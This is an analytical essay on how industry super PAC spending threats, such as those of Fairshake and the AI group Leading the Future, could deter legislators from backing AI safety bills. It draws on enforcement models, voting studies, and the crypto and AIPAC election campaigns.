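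The idea comes from work on law enforcement, where police or tax offices can't punish everyone. Mark Kleiman's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2009) illustrates it with two people, Al and Bob, who can each obey a rule at a cost of $10 or break it and risk a $15 penalty. The authorities can punish only one of them. If they would choose at random between two offenders, each expects to lose $7.50, which is less than the cost of obeying, so both break the rule. If the authorities announce that they would punish Al first, he obeys to avoid a certain $15 penalty. Bob would then be the only offender, so he obeys too, and nobody is penalized. *The dynamics of deterrence* (Kleiman and Kilmer, 2009) presents a formal version and finds that concentrating sanctions in this way can reduce the punishment needed to change behavior, especially when warnings come first.

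*Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity* (Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon, 2020) models tax collection when some people can't or won't comply. Each of them uses up an audit, so people far enough down the audit list are safe. Legislators who would never abandon a bill can protect their colleagues in the same way, by using up money the industry could spend against those colleagues.

Suppose one supporter in ten is immovable in this sense, the opponent can punish two, and legislators decide in list order, seeing what those ahead of them did. Supporters withdraw until two immovable ones have refused, and everyone after that is safe. On average the bill loses $T(1-q)/q$ supporters, where $q$ is the immovable share, or 18 here. In the chamber of 150, a bill with 110 supporters can lose 34 and would fail only about one time in nine, while a bill with 80 can lose 4 and would fail nearly nine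 times in ten. So a large margin does help against an ordered threat after all, provided that some members are immovable.

This protection depends on legislators being able to see the refusals. If they have to guess what the members above them will do, someone who stands to lose 10 for a benefit of 0.5 stays only if he is at least 95 percent sure that two immovable colleagues are above him. On the same assumptions, members as far down as the 46th name would withdraw, and the bill with 110 supporters would normally fail. Early public pledges from members who won't change their minds therefore protect a bill better than private assurances.

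The opponent also chooses the order of its list of targets. Chassang and colleagues show that an enforcer should begin with the groups most likely to comply and cheapest to pursue. An opponent who knew exactly which legislators would never give in would put them at the bottom of the list, where they would protect nobody.

### How well ordered threats work on real people

Chassang and colleagues also tested ordered threats in an online experiment. Participants played in groups of ten, and each owed 100 points but could settle early for 80 to 92. The experimenters could audit only two people per group and made two people in each group unable to settle. When they chose whom to audit at random, 47.7 percent of those able to settle did so. The share rose to 54.4 percent when participants knew their place in line, and to 66.6 percent when they could also see their place move up as others settled.

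In theory, nearly everyone who could settle should have done so once the order was known. Fewer did, probably because it is hard to work through so many steps of other people's reasoning. Legislators have staff, party leaders and lobbyists to do that for them, so they may come closer to the theory than people recruited online for a few dollars. The results also suggest that an opponent might strengthen its threat by telling each legislator privately how few names remain above his.

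A field test in Peru avoided long chains of reasoning by threatening only a few people at a time. Kapon, Del Carpio and Chassang (2024), in *Using Divide-and-Conquer to Improve Tax Collection*, worked with a district of Lima that could pursue only some of the people who owed it property tax. The district kept each batch of threats small enough to be believable and moved on to others as people paid. With a sample of 13,432 taxpayers, Kapon and colleagues estimate that the method would raise revenue by roughly 10 percent without additional enforcement.

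A super PAC is in a weaker position than a tax office. The taxpayers already owed the money, the district had legal power to collect it, and they could end the matter by paying. An ordered threat works on legislators only if they believe that the group will spend the money and that its advertisements will do real harm. It also has to reach them while they can still change sides, which means before the vote or before they introduce the next bill. Leading the Future named Bores as its first target after both houses had passed the RAISE Act, so he could no longer avoid being targeted by changing his vote on it. Announcing a first target may have frightened other legislators, but the group didn't publish the order in which it would target them.

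### Why numbers do least for the sponsor

A bill's supporters have an order even if the opponent publishes nothing, because somebody has to introduce the bill and that person's name stays attached to it.

Suppose the opponent always spends one of its two campaigns on the sponsor and picks the other target at random from the remaining supporters. The sponsor expects to lose 10 whether there are 60 supporters or 110. Each of the others expects to lose about 0.17 with 60 supporters and about 0.09 with 110. In this example, a larger coalition does not reduce the sponsor's expected loss, even though the sponsor usually does the work of building it.

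Sponsors get more credit for a bill than other supporters do, and they often believe in it more. But in this example, a sponsor will go ahead only if the bill is worth more than 10 to them, which is twenty times what it is worth to an ordinary supporter. Sharing sponsorship can reduce the expected loss. If five members introduce the bill together and the opponent picks two of them at random to punish, each expects to lose 4. However, the five also have to share the credit, and an opponent that wants to make an example of one recognisable member can still choose the best known.

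If an opponent can scare off sponsors, the size of the potential coalition doesn't matter, because no coalition forms. Boston police used this principle in the 1990s in Operation Ceasefire, which Chassang and colleagues cite as a practical success of the ordered approach. Police told gang members they would concentrate on the first few gang murders after a certain date. If no gang wants to go first, none of the killings happen. A promise to spend heavily against whoever introduces the next AI safety bill has the same structure, and the opponent needs money for only one campaign.

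Sponsors may also lose their allies' support. Rafael Di Tella told ProMarket that in the cases he and his coauthors observed, reformers' own parties often left them alone to face later attacks such as media smear campaigns and lengthy litigation. If legislators have seen this happen to a colleague, a long list of cosponsors won't do much to reassure the next lead sponsor.

### Reducing the harm instead of adding supporters

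Advocates can also lower $L$ directly through counter-spending, which is election money spent to defend a targeted legislator. In Chamon and Kaplan's model, only the difference between the two candidates' spending affects voters, so a dollar of defense cancels a dollar of attack. If the opponent can carry out two punishments and the bill is worth 0.5 to each supporter, lowering $L$ has the following effect.

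| Harm to a targeted legislator | Supporters needed if targets are random | Result if the order is announced |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | more than 40 | everyone withdraws |
| 5 | more than 20 | everyone withdraws |
| 1 | more than 4 | everyone withdraws |
| 0.4 | any number | everyone stays |

When targets are chosen at random, halving the harm to each target protects a coalition as much as doubling its size. A coalition of 30 that would otherwise collapse holds once the harm falls below 7.5. If the order of targets is announced, counter-spending achieves nothing in this simple version unless it cancels more than 95 percent of the harm, because each legislator in turn is otherwise still sure to lose more than 0.5. Less may be enough if some members would hold firm anyway.

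A defense fund, like a threat, can influence many legislators with a single sum. If the opponent can afford two campaigns, a fund big enough to match both can promise protection to all 60 supporters. If the fund can match only one, the random threshold falls from 40 to 20. The promise costs nothing if the opponent doesn't spend. It can also protect the sponsor, whom additional supporters can't help. But the fund has to exist, and legislators have to trust it, before they decide whether to support the bill.

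The model simplifies real campaigns. Advertisements defending a legislator may not undo an attack's effect on voters, and money can't restore the months he spent responding to it. Advocates with much less money than the industry also can't match its spending in several races at once, so they would have to choose which legislators to defend.

Backlash, the support a candidate gains from being attacked by an unpopular interest, lowers $L$ without costing advocates anything. If it is strong enough, the attack helps the target and the threat disappears. Dal Bó and colleagues point out that an attack can backfire by suggesting that the official is honest, but it can still work if the public doesn't know who is behind it. They also expect threats to do less harm to popular politicians. Backlash protects candidates only if voters learn who paid for the advertisements and dislike the funder for it.

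### What to measure

Spending totals are a poor guide to whether a threat works. A group that all legislators fear may spend almost nothing, and heavy spending may mean that legislators keep defying it. Comparing the votes of attacked and unattacked members can also mislead, because the attacked members may be the ones who would never have changed their votes. Evidence of deterrence has to come from legislators whom nobody attacked. After a colleague's defeat, they might withdraw as cosponsors, accept weaker versions of bills or stop introducing them. The change should be largest among those who most resemble the colleague, for example because they face a primary in a similar district.

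The harm to a target should be measurable as a change in the chance of losing, compared with similar candidates who weren't attacked. A defeat alone is weak evidence of harm, because some targets would have lost anyway.

The number of legislators an opponent can punish depends on what a damaging campaign costs. If it costs $5 million, $100 million pays for 20 campaigns, and most members of a large coalition can expect to escape. If $250,000 is enough in a state legislative district, the same money pays for 400 campaigns. Most bills have fewer supporters than that, so the opponent could target every supporter, and the size of the coalition would not protect them.

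## Statistical studies of electoral threat and legislators' votes

Members of Congress rarely lose primaries. Of those who had sought reelection since 1970, 2.8 percent lost their primaries, according to Brookings (2018). For state legislators, Ballotpedia's *Defeated state legislative incumbents, 2022* counts 229 primary defeats that year, or 4.7 percent. Such low rates could mean that primary threats are weak, or that legislators avoid defeat by giving in early. To tell which, researchers have to test whether legislators vote differently when a primary becomes more dangerous. Most of this research concerns Congress and pressure to take more extreme positions, so it applies only loosely to an industry that objects to one bill.

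### Voting before and after a primary

*Do Primary Elections Exacerbate Congressional Polarization?* (Fowler and Fu 2026) is the largest study, covering about 8 million votes that individual members of Congress cast from 1995 to 2022. States hold their primaries at different times, mostly between March and September, so for about six months some members have already won their nomination while others still face primary voters. Fowler and Fu measured how members' voting changed after their primaries, compared with members of the same party who voted on the same bills but had primaries at other times. They counted a vote as extreme if a Republican took the conservative side or a Democrat took the liberal side. By that definition, 78 percent of House votes are extreme.

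After their primaries, House members were 0.23 percentage points less likely to cast an extreme vote, and senators were 0.69 points less likely. If every member always voted as if the primary had just passed, the voting gap between the parties would shrink by about 1 percent.

The effect in the House seems to grow with the threat of a primary defeat. It was 0.15 points for members without a primary challenger and 0.39 for members with one. It was 0.70 when the challenger had raised more than $50,000, and 0.91 when that challenger was also more extreme than the incumbent. The estimates are too imprecise for the differences between the groups to be statistically significant, but even the largest estimate is below 1 point.

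A small average could still hide a large effect on a few bills. The data contain roughly 1,200 votes per House member in each two-year Congress, and 0.23 percent of that is about three. A threat that made every member switch sides on three of those votes and changed nothing else would produce the same average. On the parties' own priority bills, the estimated effect in the House was only 0.19 points, and the margin of error rules out anything much above 1 point. But party leaders press members hard on those bills, and they may let members decide for themselves on an AI safety bill.

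The method also misses part of the threat, because a member who has just won a primary will usually face another one later. Fowler and Fu partly address this by looking at members who were very unlikely to run again. The effect for these members was similar, though slightly larger.

Between the deadline for challengers to enter the race and the primary itself, House members were 0.6 percentage points more likely to miss a vote, and senators 0.9 points. Moderates and more extreme members missed votes at about the same rate, so most of them were probably campaigning rather than avoiding difficult decisions. But if a bill needs 76 yes votes regardless of attendance, an absent supporter hurts its chances as much as one who votes no.

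### When a threat prevents the challenge

Earlier researchers mostly compared members who had faced primary challengers with members who hadn't, and their results conflict. Robert Boatright, whose work Fowler and Fu review, found in 2013 that competitive primaries did not affect roll-call voting, but he used ideology scores that are poorly suited to detecting a temporary change in one member's behavior. In a 2022 study, Meyer found that senators with a challenger sided with their party's whip more often in the months before the primary. Jewitt and Treul found in 2019 that majority-party members who had beaten an extreme challenger voted with their party less often in the next Congress.

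Unite America, a group that campaigns to change the primary system, reports a much larger effect. It found that incumbents facing an extreme challenger were about 0.24 points more extreme on an ideological scale than those facing a moderate one, a difference it compares to the gap between a centrist Republican and a more conservative one. The analysis controls for features of the district and the incumbent, but challengers choose whom to run against partly based on the legislator's voting record.

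Hirano, Snyder and colleagues (2010), in *Primary Elections and Partisan Polarization in the U.S. Congress*, set out this problem in a short model. Let $T$ be the underlying threat of a primary challenge, $N$ how extreme a member's voting record is, and $C$ the competition the member actually faces. Leaving out chance and personal factors,

$$N = \beta_1 T, \qquad C = \beta_2 T - \gamma N$$

A greater threat makes members vote more extremely, and an extreme record scares off challengers. Substituting the first equation into the second gives

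$$C = (\beta_2 - \gamma\beta_1)T$$

Suppose $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are both 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.9. A one-unit increase in the threat then changes voting by one unit but raises visible competition by only 0.1. A researcher who looked only at actual challenges would see almost no change in the threat, even though every member had responded to it. Campaign money can be misleading in the same way in the iceberg model, where a successful threat results in no spending.

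Hirano and colleagues therefore measured the threat indirectly, by how often each party's primaries were contested for lesser statewide offices, such as treasurer or auditor. A senator's voting record should have less influence on those races. Using senators' records from 1948 to 2006, they compared each senator with the party average. A large increase in contested primaries, of two standard deviations, was associated with a change of less than 0.16 standard deviations in how extreme a senator's votes were. This change was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the margin of error allows for an effect of about a third of a standard deviation, so a moderate response to threats is still possible. The data also end before super PACs existed.

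They also studied seven states that made primaries mandatory between 1938 and 1976. Members from those states did not vote more extremely afterward, and House members became slightly more moderate. Primaries also removed few moderates from the Senate. Of 50 moderate senators who served more than one term from about 1969 onward, five lost a primary and ten lost a general election. Most of the others retired, some perhaps because they expected to lose.

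### What legislators fear

Surveys suggest a much stronger effect of electoral threat than voting records do. Anderson, Butler and Harbridge-Yong (2020), in *Legislators Reject Half-Loaf Compromises Because They Fear Voter Retribution*, asked why state legislators turn down compromises that would move policy closer to what they want. Legislators were 21 percent less likely to vote for a compromise when they believed voters were very likely to punish them for it. The true effect may be smaller, since legislators who dislike a compromise may be quicker to believe that voters will punish them for it.

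The chapter belongs to a book, *Rejecting Compromise*, for which the same researchers also surveyed state legislators in person. *Primary Voters as the Source of Punishment* reports that legislators mostly feared primary voters, more than general-election voters or campaign donors. If so, an industry group has to convince legislators that its advertising will turn primary voters against them, because it can't rely on their fear of losing donations.

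Legislators' fear that primary voters will punish them for compromising is partly mistaken. *Voter Punishment Is Rare but Real* describes a survey experiment in which most voters, including most primary voters, rewarded legislators for compromising. The exceptions were primary voters from the legislator's own party who opposed compromise on the specific issue. Advocates could therefore make legislators less afraid to support AI rules by showing them evidence of what their own primary voters think about those rules. This would help less if the industry's advertisements attacked the legislator over something else.

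### The natural experiment after Citizens United

Before the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* ruling in January 2010, 23 states banned corporations from making independent expenditures, meaning money spent for or against a candidate without coordinating with any candidate. The ruling ended those bans at once, so legislators in these states faced possible corporate spending against them, while the rules in the other states stayed the same. Because the states didn't choose the timing, the ruling provides a better test of how the threat of spending affects legislators' votes than a comparison of states with strict and lenient laws.

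The *Citizens United* ruling seems to have changed who won some elections. In *The Business of American Democracy* (2016), Klumpp, Mialon and Williams estimate that it raised Republicans' chances of winning state house races by about 4 percentage points overall, and by 10 or more in several states. *After Citizens United* (2020), by Abdul-Razzak, Prato and Wolton, also finds Republican gains. This is evidence that outside money can get legislators replaced, but it does not show that those who kept their seats changed their votes.

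Gilens, Patterson and Haines (2021), in *Campaign Finance Regulations and Public Policy*, looked at the laws that followed. They compared each affected state with a weighted average of unaffected states, choosing the weights so that the two had similar policies from 2000 to 2009. From 2010 to 2016, the affected states' top corporate tax rates were on average about 4 percent (roughly 0.28 percentage points) lower than this comparison predicted. In the eight states that had banned corporate but not union spending, the reduction was about 8 percent. Laws on civil lawsuits also shifted in favor of business. Gilens and colleagues found no significant change in laws on guns, abortion or the government's power to take private property.

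Slattery, Tazhitdinova and Robinson (2022), in *Corporate Political Spending and State Tax Policy*, dispute the tax result. They compared percentage changes in 21 affected states and 27 others up to 2020, and found no statistically significant effect on tax rates, tax revenue or tax breaks for individual companies. They consider their method more robust and less subjective than that of Gilens and colleagues. Yet their best estimate for the corporate tax rate was a reduction of about 5 percent, close to the 4 percent they were disputing. The two teams disagree mainly about whether such a small change could be due to chance. For most tax rates, Slattery and colleagues could rule out only changes larger than 10 to 20 percent, and they write in the abstract of the published version (2023) that their results allow for a moderate effect on corporate tax rates and revenue.

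Even if the effect is real, legislators' fear of corporate spending may not have caused it. If Republican gains alone explained the effect, gun and abortion laws would probably have moved as well, but corporate money may have helped elect legislators who were particularly friendly to business. Gilens and colleagues suggest that corporations can have influence without spending much if officeholders know they could spend more, but did not test this separately. Corporations could already influence legislators through lobbying, executives' donations and other means before 2010, so the end of the bans may have added only modestly to the pressure. A super PAC with over $100 million and one main issue could add more pressure on the legislators it threatens.

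### After a colleague's defeat

None of these studies directly measures how legislators respond when a group attacks or defeats one of their colleagues. This is the effect that matters most for AI bills, and research on it is scarce. Fowler and Fu come closest with the case of Eric Cantor, a senior Republican leader in the House who lost his 2014 primary to a little-known challenger. If his defeat had made other members more afraid of primaries, their voting should have changed more sharply around later primary dates. Fowler and Fu found that the effect of primary dates in the House was largest from about 2010 to 2014 and did not rise afterward.

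This is only weak evidence against deterrence. Members who became more cautious all year round would vote the same way before and after their primaries, so comparing those votes would not reveal the change. Cantor also wasn't defeated by an industry punishing him over one bill, so other members had no single vote to avoid.

Better evidence will be hard to get, partly because there are so few cases. An average of only about four House members lose a primary each election year. Spending groups also choose their targets. Suppose a group attacks ten incumbents who each have a 30 percent chance of losing anyway, and four of them lose. Its spending probably caused one of those defeats, but someone who compares the 40 percent loss rate with the usual 2.8 percent would credit the group with nearly all four. The same comparison can understate the effect of spending if the group chooses prominent targets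 who are unusually popular at home.

Legislators may also be reacting to something else that happened at the same time. When Ballotpedia (2026) published its tally, 11 incumbents had lost congressional primaries in 2026, and the number who lost to non-incumbents had already tied 2022 for the most since 2014. Redistricting contributed to some of the defeats. McIntire and Altimari (2026) reported in *At the Races* that the Republicans who had lost by late May were all at odds with President Trump. If other Republicans became more cautious about AI bills afterward, they might have been reacting to Trump's power over primary voters and not to an AI super PAC.

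### Bills that never reach a vote

Roll-call studies can't detect a threat that stops a bill before it reaches a vote. Suppose ten legislators in different states plan to introduce AI safety bills, and six drop the idea after a well-publicised political attack on a sponsor elsewhere. If the other four bills pass with their usual majorities, the voting records will show no deterrence, although the threat has stopped more than half of the planned bills. Support might appear to rise, because sponsors who expect a comfortable majority are the most likely to go ahead.

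Fowler and Fu's method has the same limitation. They compare members who voted on the same bill, which prevents differences between bills from distorting the results but excludes any bill that leaders kept off the floor during primary season. Their review mentions one study of an earlier stage, published in 2023, in which Barton found that members with an extreme primary challenger cosponsored more partisan bills. So electoral threats can affect which bills legislators cosponsor, at least when the threat rewards taking a position. An industry threat would reward staying silent, which is harder to measure.

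Studies of enacted laws avoid part of this problem because they measure whether the law changed, which also depends on whether anyone introduced a bill. The results on tax rates and lawsuits therefore include any effect on sponsors and committee chairs, but the studies can't separate that effect from the effects of changed votes or newly elected members.

### How many votes a bill might lose

The estimates imply very different numbers of lost votes for a bill that needs 76 votes in a 150-member chamber. The table assumes that every supporter would otherwise vote yes, and treats the congressional estimates as if they measured the chance that a supporter drops out.

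| Assumed effect of the threat | Votes lost from 80 supporters | Votes lost from 110 supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Average House member (0.23 points) | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Well-funded, more extreme challenger (0.91 points) | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| One supporter in three expects punishment (21 percent less likely to vote yes) | 5.6 | 7.7 |
| Every supporter expects punishment (21 percent less likely to vote yes) | 16.8 | 23.1 |

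The bill with 80 supporters can lose 4 votes and still pass, and the bill with 110 can lose 34. Both pass if the effect is as small as Fowler and Fu's averages. The bill with 80 fails if a third of its supporters expect punishment, but the bill with 110 passes even if all of its supporters expect it. If every supporter expects punishment, a bill would need about 97 supporters to keep 76 on average.

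The voting records probably understate the effect of a threat aimed at one bill, because they include many votes that involved no threat. The survey figure probably overstates it, because a super PAC is unlikely to convince every supporter of a bill that it will punish them. It seems reasonable to plan for losing up to about a tenth of a bill's supporters, or a fifth in a severe case. Neither figure covers sponsors who decide not to introduce a bill.

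## Earlier spending campaigns on cryptocurrency and Israel policy

Two earlier campaigns resemble the AI case much more closely than the primaries covered by the general studies do. In each, a rich group with one main issue spent heavily against a few members of Congress. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that was the model for Leading the Future, became well known in the 2024 elections. The American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a lobby that supports US aid to Israel, has spent on elections since 2022 through a super PAC, the United Democracy Project.

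### Four defeats in 2024

Fairshake attacked Katie Porter, a House Democrat from California, when she ran for the Senate. According to The New Yorker's *Silicon Valley's Influence Game* (2024), she learned three weeks before the March primary that the group, which she had never heard of, planned to spend about $10 million against her. She had needed years to raise $30 million for her entire campaign. The advertisements called her a liar and a bully. She came third. The Nerd Reich's *Crypto's strategy of lies and terror* notes that she had taken no position against crypto. A political operative quoted by Lawyers, Guns & Money (2024) called her "a perfect choice" because attacking her warned anyone who was even slightly critical of the industry.

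The money may not have decided the result. California's primary sends the top two candidates to the general election regardless of party. Adam Schiff, who finished first, had raised far more than Porter, and his advertising helped a Republican, Steve Garvey, take second place.

Sherrod Brown of Ohio was a more obvious target because he was a crypto skeptic and chaired the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees much of the industry's legislation. Fairshake spent about $40 million against him, and he lost to the Republican Bernie Moreno by just under 4 percentage points. Fairshake quickly claimed credit. NOTUS's *Sherrod Brown Eclipsed Jon Husted's Fundraising* quotes the Republican senator Tim Scott saying, "Literally, the industry put Bernie Moreno in the Senate." But all sides spent over $500 million on the race, so Fairshake's share was only about 8 percent. Donald Trump also won Ohio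 by about 11 points that day, so Brown did much better than his party's presidential candidate.

AIPAC's super PAC spent roughly $15 million to defeat Jamaal Bowman, a New York Democrat and strong critic of Israel, in his June 2024 primary. It spent about $8.5 million against Cori Bush of Missouri in August. Bowman lost by about 17 points and Bush by about 5. Much of the advertising attacked their votes against President Biden's infrastructure law rather than their views on Israel. Both also had legal troubles: Bowman had pleaded guilty to setting off a false fire alarm in a House office building, and federal investigators were examining Bush's campaign spending on security.

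The two campaigns overlapped. Fairshake also spent against Bowman and Bush, and Semafor's *Did crypto get unlikely help becoming a campaign kingmaker?* found that AIPAC's employees, its political action committee and its super PAC together put $32.09 million into 29 races in which Fairshake spent money. A person with knowledge of Fairshake's deliberations said its executives often discussed what AIPAC would do. Fairshake says it chooses candidates by their support for digital assets policy. If it did follow AIPAC into races, it earned some of its reputation for defeating candidates in contests that AIPAC was already trying to win.

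### How Democrats voted on crypto bills

Many observers concluded that Congress had become wary of opposing the crypto industry. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* (2025) argues that Fairshake probably convinced many politicians to go easy on crypto to avoid being attacked. Lawmakers might also have voted for the industry's bills because the industry had persuaded or rewarded them, or because they already agreed with it. Most Republicans backed the main bills throughout, so any effect of the spending is more likely to show in Democrats' votes.

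The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, regulates stablecoins, digital tokens tied to a currency such as the dollar. The Clarity Act would have divided supervision of the wider crypto market between two federal agencies, as would an earlier bill, FIT21. Another bill would have stopped the Federal Reserve from issuing a digital dollar. The July 2025 figures come from the House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of July 17, 2025* (2025). The Senate figures include the independents who sit with the Democrats.

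| Vote | Date | Democrats for | Democrats against |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT21, House | May 2024 | 71 | 133 |
| GENIUS Act, Senate | June 2025 | 18 | 28 |
| GENIUS Act, House | July 2025 | 102 | 110 |
| Clarity Act, House | July 2025 | 78 | 134 |
| Digital dollar ban, House | July 2025 | 2 | 210 |
| Clarity Act, Senate vote to proceed | September 2026 | 0 | 46 |

Lawyers, Guns & Money cites the FIT21 vote, two months after Porter's defeat, as a sign that her loss had scared members into supporting the bill. Brown's much more famous defeat in Ohio came between that vote and the House vote on the Clarity Act. Between the two votes, Democratic support for this kind of bill rose from 35 to 37 percent of those voting. The texts and some of the members had changed, and Porter's defeat may already have frightened some Democrats by May 2024. Still, if Brown's defeat had made House Democrats more afraid,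 their support would probably have risen more.

House Democrats also voted very differently on three crypto bills on a single day. They faced the same super PAC, Fairshake, each time, but 102 supported one bill and only 2 supported another. A general fear of seeming hostile to crypto can't explain that difference, though members may have thought Fairshake cared more about some bills than others.

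The Senate provides some evidence for each explanation. In May 2025, six months after Brown lost, a group of Democrats who had supported the GENIUS Act blocked it because of concern about the Trump family's crypto business. The vote to proceed failed 48–49, according to American Banker's *Stablecoin bill fails procedural vote as Democrats back out*. Several of these Democrats said they still wanted to pass a bill, and after more negotiation, 18 voted for it in June. This looks like bargaining by people who agreed with the general aim. Senators terrified of Fairshake would have been unlikely to publicly block a bill it supported.

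White's list of the Senate votes by name allows a rough test of whether fear of super PAC spending influenced Democrats' votes on the GENIUS Act. Thirteen Democrats held seats that were up for election in 2026. Five of the nine who were running again voted for the bill, and none of the four who were retiring did. Among the 34 Democrats whose seats were not up, 13 voted for it. Fear would produce this pattern, since a super PAC can't threaten someone who is leaving. But there were only four retirees, and older senators may simply like crypto less.

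It is hard to tell whether legislators support an industry because it helped elect them or because they already agreed with it. Crypto groups spent about $10 million each to help Ruben Gallego and Elissa Slotkin win Senate seats in 2024. Gallego voted for the GENIUS Act, and Brave New Coin's *Senate Banking Committee Advances CLARITY Act in 15-9 Vote* names him as one of only two Democrats who supported the Clarity Act in committee in May 2026. If Fairshake picked him because he was already friendly to crypto, the money changed who sat in the Senate but not any senator's views.

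Election money helped build an oversized coalition for the GENIUS Act, the stablecoin law. CNA's *Crypto's midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (2026) reports that the crypto industry spent roughly half a billion dollars over two election cycles to gather allies in both parties, and that the dozens of lawmakers it helped elect in 2024 later came together to pass the law. With 430 House members voting, the bill got 308 votes, 92 more than the 216 it needed. Republicans supplied 206 of those votes, so ten Democrats would have been enough. In the Senate, where a bill normally needs 60 votes to reach a final vote, the 50 Republican supporters couldn't have passed it alone.

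Legislators seem to have cast most of the 2025 votes because they already agreed with the industry, which had helped elect some of them. Fear of its spending may have persuaded some Democrats, but it isn't clear that their votes decided the result.

### When the threats stopped working

Fairshake announced that it had $193 million in late January 2026, the same week that the Clarity Act came before a Senate committee. The committee advanced the bill without bipartisan support (Fortune, 2026). On 15 September the full Senate refused to take it up. WYSO's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports that the vote was 49–50, with four Republicans joining every Democrat who voted in opposing it. One of the four, Thom Tillis, voted no so that the Senate could reconsider the bill later.

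Davis-Diver (2026) says in *The Big Crypto Whiff* that the industry had regularly threatened a repeat of Ohio. Yet even Jon Ossoff, who was seeking reelection in closely divided Georgia, voted no. Gallego and Angela Alsobrooks had supported the bill in committee but did not rescue it on the floor. This vote rules out a very strong form of the fear explanation, in which vulnerable Democrats do whatever Fairshake wants.

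The Democrats' stated objections were to the bill's terms. Many wanted a stronger clause to stop presidents and other officials from profiting from crypto, and they didn't trust Trump's Justice Department to enforce the proposed one. Trump had disclosed that he and his family earned $1.4 billion from crypto the previous year. Community banks, which were organised and had local influence, also opposed the bill because they feared that customers would move deposits into stablecoins that paid rewards. Long (2026) reports that bank trade groups tried to turn Republicans on the committee against the bill, and that the American Bankers Association urged its member chief executives to press senators directly.

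Voting as a large group probably also protected the Democrats. A Senate race like Ohio's costs the industry around $60 million, so $193 million would pay for about three. If a party's members voted no together, most of them could therefore expect to avoid being targeted, as in the random-targeting model.

Fairshake also weakened its own threat by its choice of targets. Brown became more careful about crypto when he ran again in 2026. Ackley's *Crypto super PAC draws notice, fear with huge campaign war chest* reports that his campaign told Bloomberg Government he recognised crypto as part of the American economy and would keep "an open mind". This is some of the clearest evidence of an effect on a politician's behavior, although Brown was someone Fairshake had already defeated, not a bystander. The industry still attacked him, but it did not go after Susan Collins, a Maine Republican who voted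 against the Clarity Act. Gallego complained about this difference after the election. Other legislators have less reason to give in when the industry attacks a skeptic who has softened and spares a senator who voted no.

### Fairshake's 2026 record

In Ohio, crypto groups spent about $64 million to keep Brown from winning the Senate seat that JD Vance had given up to become vice president. CryptoPotato's *Crypto PACs Lose Key Races After Spending Millions in Midterms* (2026) attributes $56.5 million of this to Fairshake and $7.5 million to the Digital Freedom Fund, which is backed by the founders of the crypto exchange Gemini. With about 97 percent of the vote counted, Brown had beaten Jon Husted 49.7 to 45.5 percent.

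Brown did about 8 points better than in 2024, while the industry's spending against him rose by more than half. Most of that improvement could have come from a strong national year for Democrats, who won both houses of Congress. Brown might have won by more without the industry's spending. The result still shows that a candidate with a strong following can win against the industry's most expensive campaign, at least when national political conditions favor his party.

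Fairshake claimed that it backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92 percent. By the researcher Molly White's count in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026), Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of the $154.5 million it spent went to candidates who lost.

The 74 wins are almost no evidence of whether money changes results, because these candidates would probably have won without help. Small gifts to safe winners can still buy goodwill. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that 26 seats each drew nearly identical crypto spending of about $150,000. Ten wins in 18 competitive races is close to what even odds would give, although the races Fairshake picked may have been harder or easier than that.

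The cryptocurrency industry lost three of its four competitive general elections, which implies nine wins in the other fourteen contests, mostly primaries. The second figure is more relevant to the sponsor of an AI bill in a safe district. But the industry also lost some expensive primaries. It spent $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton in the Illinois Senate primary and $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford in a Chicago House district, and both won. White wrote in *Issue 103* at the time that these losses could have been due to a backlash or just to two strong candidates.

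Losing also had consequences that the threat models leave out. Brown can return to the Senate within weeks and could have a leading role in overseeing the industry. The Block's *Democratic sweep of Congress forces crypto industry to rethink Washington strategy* (2026) quotes an industry source who asked what the Ohio spending had achieved and thought the money would have done more good if spent on ordinary lobbying. In IBTimes UK's *'They're F**ked'* (2026), Sheila Warren, a former head of a crypto trade group, calls the choice of Brown as a target "boneheaded". Fairshake is keeping up the threat. Its spokesman told The Block that "'28 is a new map" and that it would be watching new and current members.

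Some Democrats whom crypto groups opposed in 2026 favor crypto legislation. Josh Turek won an Iowa Senate seat despite $700,000 in spending by the Digital Freedom Fund, and The Block's *The Digital Chamber calls Sherrod Brown's win 'most consequential unfavorable result'* (2026) lists Turek as a supporter of new market rules. If he votes for them, an observer could easily attribute his vote to the industry's threats, even though he already supported the rules.

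### Votes on Israel after Bowman and Bush

The defeats of Bowman and Bush do not seem to have deterred other Democrats for long from supporting restrictions on arms to Israel. Senator Bernie Sanders forced votes on blocking particular weapons sales, and 17 to 19 senators supported him in November 2024, a few months after the two primaries. Support fell to 15 in April 2025, but in July 2025, 27 senators, a majority of the Democratic caucus, voted to block a sale of assault rifles.

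Images of hunger in Gaza and the anger of Democratic voters are much better explanations for that rise than fear of AIPAC, which can't account for it. In a Gallup poll that month, only 8 percent of Democrats approved of Israel's military action. These votes are less informative about the House, where a seat costs far less to contest. Most of the 27 senators also weren't facing an election the next year, and they knew that the resolution would fail.

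Financial support didn't keep politicians aligned with AIPAC either. In 2022 the United Democracy Project spent about $2 million to help Valerie Foushee of North Carolina win her first primary for Congress. In 2025 she said she would no longer accept AIPAC's money. Seth Moulton of Massachusetts, who was starting a campaign for the Senate, also gave up AIPAC donations that year. Both had to consider Democratic primary voters, so fear of losing an election may well have pushed them away from AIPAC.

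Many other Democrats kept voting for aid to Israel. Most had done so for years before AIPAC created a super PAC, so prior agreement explains their votes at least as well as fear of its spending does. Roll call votes also don't show who privately wanted to restrict aid but kept quiet, or who decided not to run for Congress.

By 2026, AIPAC's name had become a liability in some Democratic primaries, and some of its spending became harder for voters to recognize. In the Illinois primaries that March, new groups such as Elect Chicago Women ran advertisements for candidates favored by AIPAC's supporters, without discussing Israel. Reporters connected the groups to AIPAC, but ordinary viewers could not have known about the connection. In an earlier special primary in New Jersey, the United Democracy Project attacked Tom Malinowski, a moderate who was open to conditions on aid, over an immigration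 vote. Analilia Mejia, a much harsher critic of Israel, won the nomination.

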